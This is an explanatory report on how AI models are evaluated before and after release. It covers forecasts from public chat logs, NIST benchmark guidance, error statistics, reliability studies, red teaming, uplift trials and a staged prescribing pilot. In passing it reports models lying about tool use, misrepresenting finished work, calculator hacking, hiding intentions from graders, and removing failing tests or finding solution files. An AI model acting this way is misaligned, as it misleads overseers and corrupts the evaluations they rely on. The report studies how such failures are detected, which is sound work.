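Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's logs, but they can use public ones such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to have their conversations published without names.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it would be a weak basis for choosing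 between two models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied five OpenAI models. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

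For the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The same study reports an average error of 3.6× for all misaligned behaviour, so the 37 probably reflects a few very large errors that another way of averaging gives less weight to. Either way, an outside evaluator shouldn't use WildChat to judge an agent.

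Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader often needs the reasoning to tell that the model was uncertain.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used an OpenAI model to flag misaligned responses. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the grading with a different judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. A judge from another company would have been a better check. WildChat also couldn't serve as a sequestered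 test, because developers can download it.

### New abilities and new uses

All these forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. That was roughly true for GPT-5.4, since the change in traffic caused errors of at most 2.5×. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

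OpenAI had such a case in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting some employees use the model again. Replaying more old chats would not have helped, because they contain few tasks like those. People had no reason to give such tasks to a model that couldn't do them.

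New uses cause the same difficulty even when the model's abilities stay the same. If a benefits office starts sending claims to a chat model, those claims will not resemble the recipe requests in last month's traffic. The office could run its own simulation on old claims, which would probably be more informative for its purposes than the developer's. Hostile users are harder to anticipate because they will write new prompts to exploit the new model's weaknesses.

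A standards body could at least make this limitation visible by asking the developer to report, a few weeks after release, how much of the new model's traffic has no close match in the sample behind the forecast. If the share is 2%, the forecast covers nearly all of what people do. If it is 30%, the developer should repeat the simulation with new prefixes and should not treat the original forecast as evidence about the unmatched traffic.

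The method also can't forecast failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one message in 200,000.

### When the developer grades itself

In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the model, wrote the graders, counted the failures and published the result. This lack of independence is still a problem, although it is a good sign that OpenAI published a result unfavourable to its main hypothesis.

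An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the graders are accurate. A grader that catches only half of all harassment might flag 20 replies per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release. The forecast would look perfect, even though the real rate is 40. The same thing can happen if a new model hides its intentions better than the old one. The grader will flag fewer replies both before and after release, so the forecast will match the result, and the developer will report an improvement that didn't happen.

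Someone outside the company would have to grade a random sample of replies, including ones that the developer's grader had passed. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. The assessors may see training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. One of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The first assessments cover training and use inside the company, so an outside check of the ChatGPT forecasts would need another agreement.

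Only OpenAI appears to have published forecasts based on WildChat and checked them against real failure rates in its own traffic, though WildChat has also been used to rank other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so it may be a better guide to those models than to others. Another large developer could fairly cheaply run its models on the same public conversations and publish its forecast errors without releasing any private chats.

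### What a standard could require

Deployment simulation is not yet accurate enough to support a pass mark. A standard could still require developers to publish a forecast and later check it. An accurate forecast would not show that a model is safe, since a developer could correctly predict that its model will fail often.

OpenAI's experience suggests what the rule would need to contain:

- The developer lodges its forecasts with an outside body before release. It may add better ones later, but the originals stay on record and receive their own score.
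- It submits the number of replies and the number of flags for each category in a form that a computer can check, which would make typing errors easier to catch.
- It names the graders, the scoring method and the period of real use that it will measure, and doesn't change them until the check is complete.
- Before release, it runs the old model on its own traffic and publishes the errors.
- After release, it publishes the error for every category next to the error from simply assuming the previous rate. An average could hide another 21-fold miss.
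- It lists the kinds of traffic that it left out.

The rule against changing the graders or the software would be the hardest to follow. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second forecast was 85% lower, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the same software, so most of the drop must have come from changes in how it measured. Those changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts, though it said it would make such checks a priority for later releases.

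The developer could run the old and new versions of the software side by side for one release. This would give it a forecast that it can check against the original method and a measure of how much the new method changes the numbers. Freezing the software permanently would be a mistake, since the old version caused some of the worst errors.

The standard would also need to set a minimum sample size. If the real rate of a failure is 5 per 100,000, a check of 200,000 replies will find about 10 cases. Chance alone could easily make that 5 or 18, so a forecast off by a factor of nearly two might still be good. With two million replies, the expected number is about 100, and a gap that large would almost certainly mean the forecast was wrong.

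## What standardised benchmarks can say about performance in use

A benchmark needs no deployment record, whereas deployment simulation needs logs from an earlier model, which outsiders rarely have. Anyone who has the questions and the scoring rule can test a model on the day it comes out, and two laboratories that follow the same written procedure should get similar scores. Standards bodies can therefore agree on how to run a benchmark long before anyone knows how a model behaves in use, though this agreement does not establish whether the score predicts that behaviour.

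### NIST's draft procedure

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guideline is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. Its nine practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

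Suppose the benefits office follows the draft to choose between two models for sorting benefit claims. It first writes down what it wants to know and which decision depends on the answer. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI also wants evaluators to note whether a benchmark measures the property directly or only by proxy. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. The office can count the share of benefit claims sorted correctly, which is a criterion. "Legal reasoning" is a construct and can't be observed directly, so the office would need a further argument that its test questions require it.

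Next, the office fixes the settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of tries per question and how much the model may reason. More reasoning usually raises the score and the cost. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens, so that a model can't outscore others simply by using more computing power. The office must also decide whether to allow internet access, since a model may look up the answers. Benchmark makers can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in their files to help detect questions that have leaked into training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test.

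*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and gives more detail on elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability, because the best prompt may suit those particular questions by chance. The network therefore recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave only about 25 for the final score, and the network notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more than the percentages.

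Evaluators should read a sample of the transcripts from test runs, because models have found solution files left in the test environment or removed tests that their code failed. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, because hosts may run the same model in a compressed form or with a shorter context window. A report that gives only the model's name therefore doesn't fully identify what the evaluator tested.

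Finally, CAISI recommends reporting the uncertainty of each score and limiting claims to what the test supports. The office could write that "Model A correctly sorted 91% of 300 claims from 2025, with this prompt and one try each" rather than "Model A is 91% accurate", which is broader than the test supports.

### Where automated benchmarks fit badly

Smith reports that, according to NIST, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, changing or involve people. A benchmark is suited to testing whether a model sorts claims correctly into 12 categories, but not to judging whether a letter to a bereaved claimant is kind. Even the sorting test may be out of date if its claims were sorted under last year's rules. If a clerk reviews every decision, the office also needs a trial with people to find out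 which of the model's mistakes the clerk will catch.

Much of what people do with frontier models is unsuitable for automatic scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate can push evaluators towards properties that a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automatic scores against human ones on a representative sample.

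The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks of the raw data were essential because they revealed invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also found that the whole test could break if a developer withdrew the AI model acting as judge. A standard that names a particular AI judge could therefore go out of date as quickly as the models it covers.

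### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. A score of 70% may be the best estimate of both, but the two estimates need different error bars.

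Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 70%.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the 20 on which the model's answer varies. For generalised accuracy, the 100 questions are a sample, and another 100 might have been easier or harder. Let p be the model's chance of getting a particular question right, n the number of questions and k the number of tries at each. The variances of the two estimates are:

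benchmark accuracy: mean of p(1 − p) / (nk)

generalised accuracy: [variance of p + mean of p(1 − p) / k] / n

In the example, the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.05 and the variance of p is 0.16. The 95% margins of error, 1.96 times the square root of each variance, are then:

| | One try per question | Ten tries per question | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.4 points | ±1.4 points | 0 |
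| Generalised accuracy | ±9.0 points | ±8.0 points | ±7.8 points |

Repeating the same 100 questions soon gives a precise estimate of how well the model answers them, but it hardly improves the estimate for the wider population of questions. Improving that estimate requires more questions. Asking 400 different questions once each would give a margin of about ±4.5 points, compared with ±8.0 from asking 100 questions ten times each, and would require 400 answers instead of 1,000.

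Many evaluators calculate one error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that this method is valid for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. In the example with one try per question, it would give ±9.0 points for both kinds of accuracy.

The choice can also change which model seems better. Suppose a second model always solves 12 of the questions that the first always fails, always fails eight that the first always solves, and otherwise performs the same. It scores 74%. With ten tries per question, the margin for the difference on this benchmark is about ±2 points, so its four-point lead is real. For similar questions in general, the margin is about ±9 points, because the models differ on only 20 questions and another set could easily have favoured the first model.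 NIST found pairs of real models with clearly different benchmark accuracy but no clear difference in generalised accuracy.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also tested generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version for answers that are right or wrong, the chance p that AI model i gets question j right follows from:

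log[p / (1 − p)] = aᵢ − dⱼ

Here aᵢ is the AI model's ability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1. The method is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. Each ability is a fixed number, since the evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models. The difficulties are random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, since the questions represent many others like them.

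A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 27% for one with a difficulty of 2 and 95% for one with a difficulty of −2. If σ is 2, averaging over the whole bell curve of difficulties gives a generalised accuracy of about 65%. This is lower than 73% because the model's chance of success falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

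Researchers can add other effects to a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) to suit their data. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) tested several language models with yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its GLMM had a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper, since some papers may be harder to interpret than others. It found no evidence that four of the language models differed from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but this doesn't show that the five are equally good.

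Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied their generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs) to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower margins of error.

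The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, a question is equally difficult for every AI model. That would be false if one developer had accidentally trained its model on the question. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and that these checks may reveal faults in the benchmark.

The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong even for people, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. In the second case, the benefits office could make a serious mistake by automating the claims its clerks find easiest.

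A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) can also separate differences in performance between questions from inconsistency across repeated answers to the same question. The models NIST examined scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions.

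The office would need to respond differently to these two patterns. If a model always fails on the same 17 out of 100 types of claim, the office can send those types to a clerk. If it fails 17% of the time on every type, there are no particular types to send, but running the model three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 92%, provided the errors are independent. Voting would not help the first model, because it would make the same mistake all three times.

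### Similar questions and real use

Generalised accuracy estimates how well a model would do on more questions of the same kind as those in the test, which may differ from the ones it gets in use. Suppose an office tests a model on 500 neatly typed claims and it sorts 95% of them correctly. The margin of error for similar claims is about ±2 percentage points. If 40% of the office's claims are handwritten or incomplete, and the model sorts only 70% of those correctly, its accuracy in use is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, far outside the margin. Testing another 5,000 typed claims would narrow the margin but make it more misleading as a guide to accuracy in use.

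The office could correct this without a deployment record for the model. It knows what its claims look like, so it can test the two kinds separately and weight the results by how often each arrives. The developer of a general-purpose model can't weight its results this way, because it has no fixed list of tasks.

Keller and colleagues write on CAISI's research blog that it is an open question how well scores for general problem solving predict performance on specific tasks. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* describes a common view that benchmark scores keep improving while real applications are much less effective.

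OpenAI's comparison of its challenging prompts with real traffic is some evidence that benchmark results can differ from performance in use. Results on the prompts were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether failures would become more or less common in real traffic. Because the prompts measure misbehaviour, this finding may not apply to benchmarks of ability.

### Accuracy and reliability

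Some of what matters in use doesn't appear in an accuracy score at all. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers describe a study of 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They carried out more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and calculated 12 measures of reliability in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
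- Robustness is whether it copes with technical faults, changes in the format of data and different wordings of the same request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is whether it keeps to set rules and how much harm results when it breaks them.

To test robustness, the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, reordered data fields, and introduced errors and delays. Agents often handled the errors and delays well, but a trivial change of wording could make them fail. Most agents also couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong. This is a serious problem for an office that hopes the model will pass difficult claims to a clerk.

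Running each task several times can greatly change how good an agent looks. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task and the runs are independent, it will succeed in all five of five runs on only about 17% of tasks. Running each task once can't distinguish this agent from one that always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

The Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest of these models are now about a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones. The researchers call the findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks.

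Some of the apparent unreliability also came from the tests. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, errors in the answer key could make an agent that was right and confident look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench also counted empty responses as successes, and that such flaws can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. As with the mislabelled police photographs, running the test more often would not remove these errors.

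The Princeton study gives good reasons to report more than accuracy. But its 12 measures also come from benchmarks, and it doesn't show how well they predict failures in use. An agent that handles the researchers' rewordings may still misread what real claimants write.

The researchers want NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation and to require repeated runs. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to qualify their claims by whether a person will check the work. An agent with 90% accuracy may be useful to a clerk who checks its work but a poor replacement for the clerk. Five runs would cost five times as much as one, though, and the NIST draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. A buyer who only wants to compare average accuracy across many kinds of question would do better to spend the money on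 more questions.

### What other critics told NIST

NFHA and 17 other civil society groups are more concerned with the choice of objective, and argue that a well-run benchmark can miss discrimination if nobody decided to look for it. For housing, lending, health care and other high-stakes uses, they want evaluators to test whether a system answers identical inputs differently for different groups of people, and whether outcomes differ between groups. They also ask for field tests and monitoring after deployment, which would go well beyond a guideline on automated benchmarks.

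The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the issue of who will use the results. Insurers, regulators and organisations that issue credentials increasingly rely on evaluations, and many of their staff lack the technical background of the NIST draft's intended readers. A qualification on page 30 of a report is of little use to an insurer who sees only the headline score.

When NIST published the draft, it said it didn't plan to publish the comments. It doesn't seem to have replied to them publicly, and its list of AI news in early December 2026 showed no final or renamed version. The November uplift draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so the final version of AI 800-2 may also get a new number. In August NIST released another draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations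 to build their own evaluations. It could help a housing agency design the kind of test NFHA wants, but it isn't a revision of AI 800-2.

Other organisations already rely on the unfinished draft. The international network refers to it throughout its guide, and a Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, cites it as a source of best practice on disclosure. The network's guide does not cover agent testing, but it directs readers to the Princeton study for agent reliability.

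### Taking the questions from real work

Building a benchmark from the work people want a model to do brings it closer to actual use. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) covers tasks from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care doctor. GPT-5 came first in the 2025 version, but the researchers found that frontier models still had substantial limitations on typical professional tasks. These results are more useful to a law firm than a score on science questions, although the four jobs cover only a small part of what people use these models for.

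Test designers can also use work records to choose tasks. Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here* reports that Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, turned lawyers' time entries into tasks for language models. Time entries are a better guide to what lawyers do than a designer's guess. But an entry such as "reviewed lease, three hours" doesn't include the lease or a reference answer, so someone still has to supply both. Harvey also has an interest in the results, so a buyer would want someone else to check the marking.

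Even with perfect records, the evaluator has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a lawyer writes 90 short emails, which take 12 minutes each, and reviews ten contracts, which take five hours each. A model does 95% of the emails and 60% of the contracts acceptably. It scores 91.5% if every task counts equally, but 69% if tasks are weighted by the time they take. The first figure is appropriate for estimating how often the lawyer will see a bad result, and the second for estimating how much of the working day the model could cover. A standard should require evaluators to state which weighting they used.

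Sampling benchmark cases from real work makes the mix of cases more realistic, and the organisation may already know the correct answers. But the sample doesn't capture how people change their requests, or what they attempt, once they have the model.

US agencies could test some of these effects directly. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI's work with the General Services Administration (GSA) will include hands-on tests in real federal workflows, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would publish the assessments.

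If agencies recorded each model's benchmark score before deployment and its error rate afterwards, they could measure how well the score predicts the error rate. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, whereas a correlation of 0.45 would pass with 20 models. Agencies could reach 20 sooner by pooling their results, but only if they used the same benchmark and counted errors the same way.

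## Trials with people and staged release

An agency that needs evidence about a new model can gather it without waiting for ordinary use. It can ask volunteers to use the model in a trial, or give the model to a few real users and check the outcomes before admitting more.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a NIST pilot that tested seven AI applications from five organisations. The applications were chatbots for one or more of three everyday tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

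- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot talks about a series without giving away the plot. The task represents keeping private or dangerous information from users.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits a person's diet. The task represents risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helps to plan a trip. The task represents the risk that a model confidently states something false.

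Everyday tasks let members of the public take part in trials without handling anything dangerous. But a chatbot that refuses to reveal how *Friends* ends may still explain how to make a poison, so the results are weak evidence about more serious risks until somebody compares them with results from tests of those risks.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes and then filled in a questionnaire. The red teaming took place in September and October 2024, and any adult living in the United States could enter the qualifying round, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

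Seven annotators then read 508 conversations. One of their questions was whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, either by giving out prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. NIST's pilot report (2025) lists 185 answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". The annotators couldn't decide in 15% of their answers, even though the conversations were only about television, food and travel. In a smaller set of ratings that NIST calls calibrated, 49 of 267 (18%) were violations. Neither set gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because the red teamers were trying to cause violations.

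NIST combined the ratings in "measurement trees", which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains. Each tree starts with individual ratings, converted to a 0-to-10 scale on which higher numbers mean more risk. The evaluators average the ratings for each question, then average the question scores separately for annotators and users, and then combine those two results for each level of testing. They use medians instead of means for some of the field-testing scores. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels.

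| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it can give a few observations a lot of influence. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a few scripted prompts, while its field testers were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems, that the chatbot may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The best argument for the tree is that it shows this disagreement, which a single average would have hidden.

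These results came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, although NIST had planned for field testing to provide a large number of human interactions. The scores also have no margins of error. For these reasons, and because the applications performed different tasks, Greenberg and colleagues don't rank them. The pilot shows that an evaluator can run all three levels of testing and combine the results, but it is weak evidence about the chatbots.

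Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). Other organisations can try the approach with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published in September 2026.

ARIA had no comparison group, so a field tester could report that a meal plan was helpful but not whether a cookbook would have been just as helpful.

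### How an uplift study works

An uplift study makes that comparison by giving one group access to an AI model and another group whatever people would otherwise use.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups differ only by chance at the start, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. If volunteers chose their own group, the AI group might attract people who were already better with computers, and the researchers would partly be measuring that skill.

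How much a model appears to help depends on what the control group uses. The benefit may be large compared with a textbook but very small compared with a search engine. Researchers also need to choose the outcome measure in advance, because if they measure 20 outcomes, they will probably find a statistically significant difference in at least one by chance.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It also depends on how often people succeed without AI, which researchers have to guess before they start.

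### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

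An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assignment relied on random numbers that NIST publishes, so anyone can check that nobody tampered with it. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

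Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These results don't establish whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial had too little power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the usual formula, a 90% chance of detecting that doubling would have required more than 400 people per group.

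The results for partial progress are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and a very large benefit for these novices is unlikely. A standard for such trials should require researchers to record intermediate steps, because too few people may finish for completion counts to show an effect.

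The trial is a poor guide to the worst case. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. Many in the AI group made limited use of the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined person might spend far longer learning to use the models well, and the models are now several generations old.

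### Medical chatbots with and without their users

A trial can also measure how much of a model's ability its users benefit from. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or any source they liked.

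When the researchers gave the cases directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

A buyer who relied on the first set of figures would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots would help patients. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures, so a developer can't simply replace the volunteers with another AI model. The chatbots all date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but finding out would require a new trial.

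### What a guideline on uplift studies could settle

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The 16 studies the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The experts did not expect three of the studies to be made public, for security or commercial reasons.

One expert's team noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, after an update the team did not control. If this happens during a study, participants who start in the first month and those who start in the third are effectively using different products. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial ended. This is closer to real life, but the result then describes access to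 a changing set of models.

It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial's control group can rarely get the drug. Some of the experts suggested monitoring or restricted laptops, and others suggested an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

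People also get better at using AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that safety studies often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they would use it after several years of practice. A trial with novices can measure only the first. Researchers could get some idea of the second by adding a group with several weeks of training, though this would make the study larger and slower.

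NIST is still accepting comments on SP 2400-801, its draft guideline about uplift studies, so researchers can press for these points. It would probably be most useful to require studies to report the model's exact version and settings, describe fully what the control group could use, and measure each participant's skill with AI before assignment. Without the first two, readers can't tell what the study compared. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is a more detailed starting point, with 33 guidelines that draw on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

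### Utah's prescribing pilot

Trials use volunteers in an artificial setting, so they always leave some doubt about how the system will perform in real use. Staged release reduces that doubt by starting real use on a small scale. The developer or regulator limits who can use the system, checks the results closely and relaxes the limits if the results are good.

Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure bound to one prescription per patient.

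| Patients | What the physician does | 95% upper limit on the error rate if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | about 3% after 100 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | about 0.6% after 500 |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | depends on the size of the sample |

In the first stage, a mistake that the physician notices never reaches the patient, but in the second stage it does. If the system's true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription. That risk is reasonable for acne creams but would be terrible for blood thinners. The short list of treatments probably improves safety more than the first 100 approvals do, because it limits how much harm a mistake can cause.

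The calculation also holds only if the physician notices every mistake. A physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may check the next ten less carefully. If the physician catches only half the mistakes, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. The state could test how many mistakes the physician catches by having a second doctor review some cases without seeing the AI's choice. Or it could add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the physician's queue in the first stage and remove them before they reach a patient.

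The weekly sample is instead meant to detect later changes. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 50, and an update raises the error rate to 1%. The sample has about a 39% chance of including a mistake each week. On average, it would take two and a half weeks to find the first one, and by then about 25 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The sample might reveal the problem sooner if it included every unusual case as well as a random selection.

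### Comparison with drug trials

New medicines go through similar stages. The US Food and Drug Administration describes a first phase with 20 to 100 people, a second with up to several hundred and a third with 300 to 3,000. Monitoring continues after approval because some side effects are too rare to detect even in the third phase.

Utah's numbers are similar to those in the first two phases of drug trials, but drug trials have two advantages. The first is that large trials normally include a control group, which shows researchers how patients would have done without the new drug. Utah's physician can count the AI's mistakes, but that doesn't show whether doctors make fewer. The state could find out by randomly sending some applicants to a doctor and having independent reviewers judge both sets of prescriptions.

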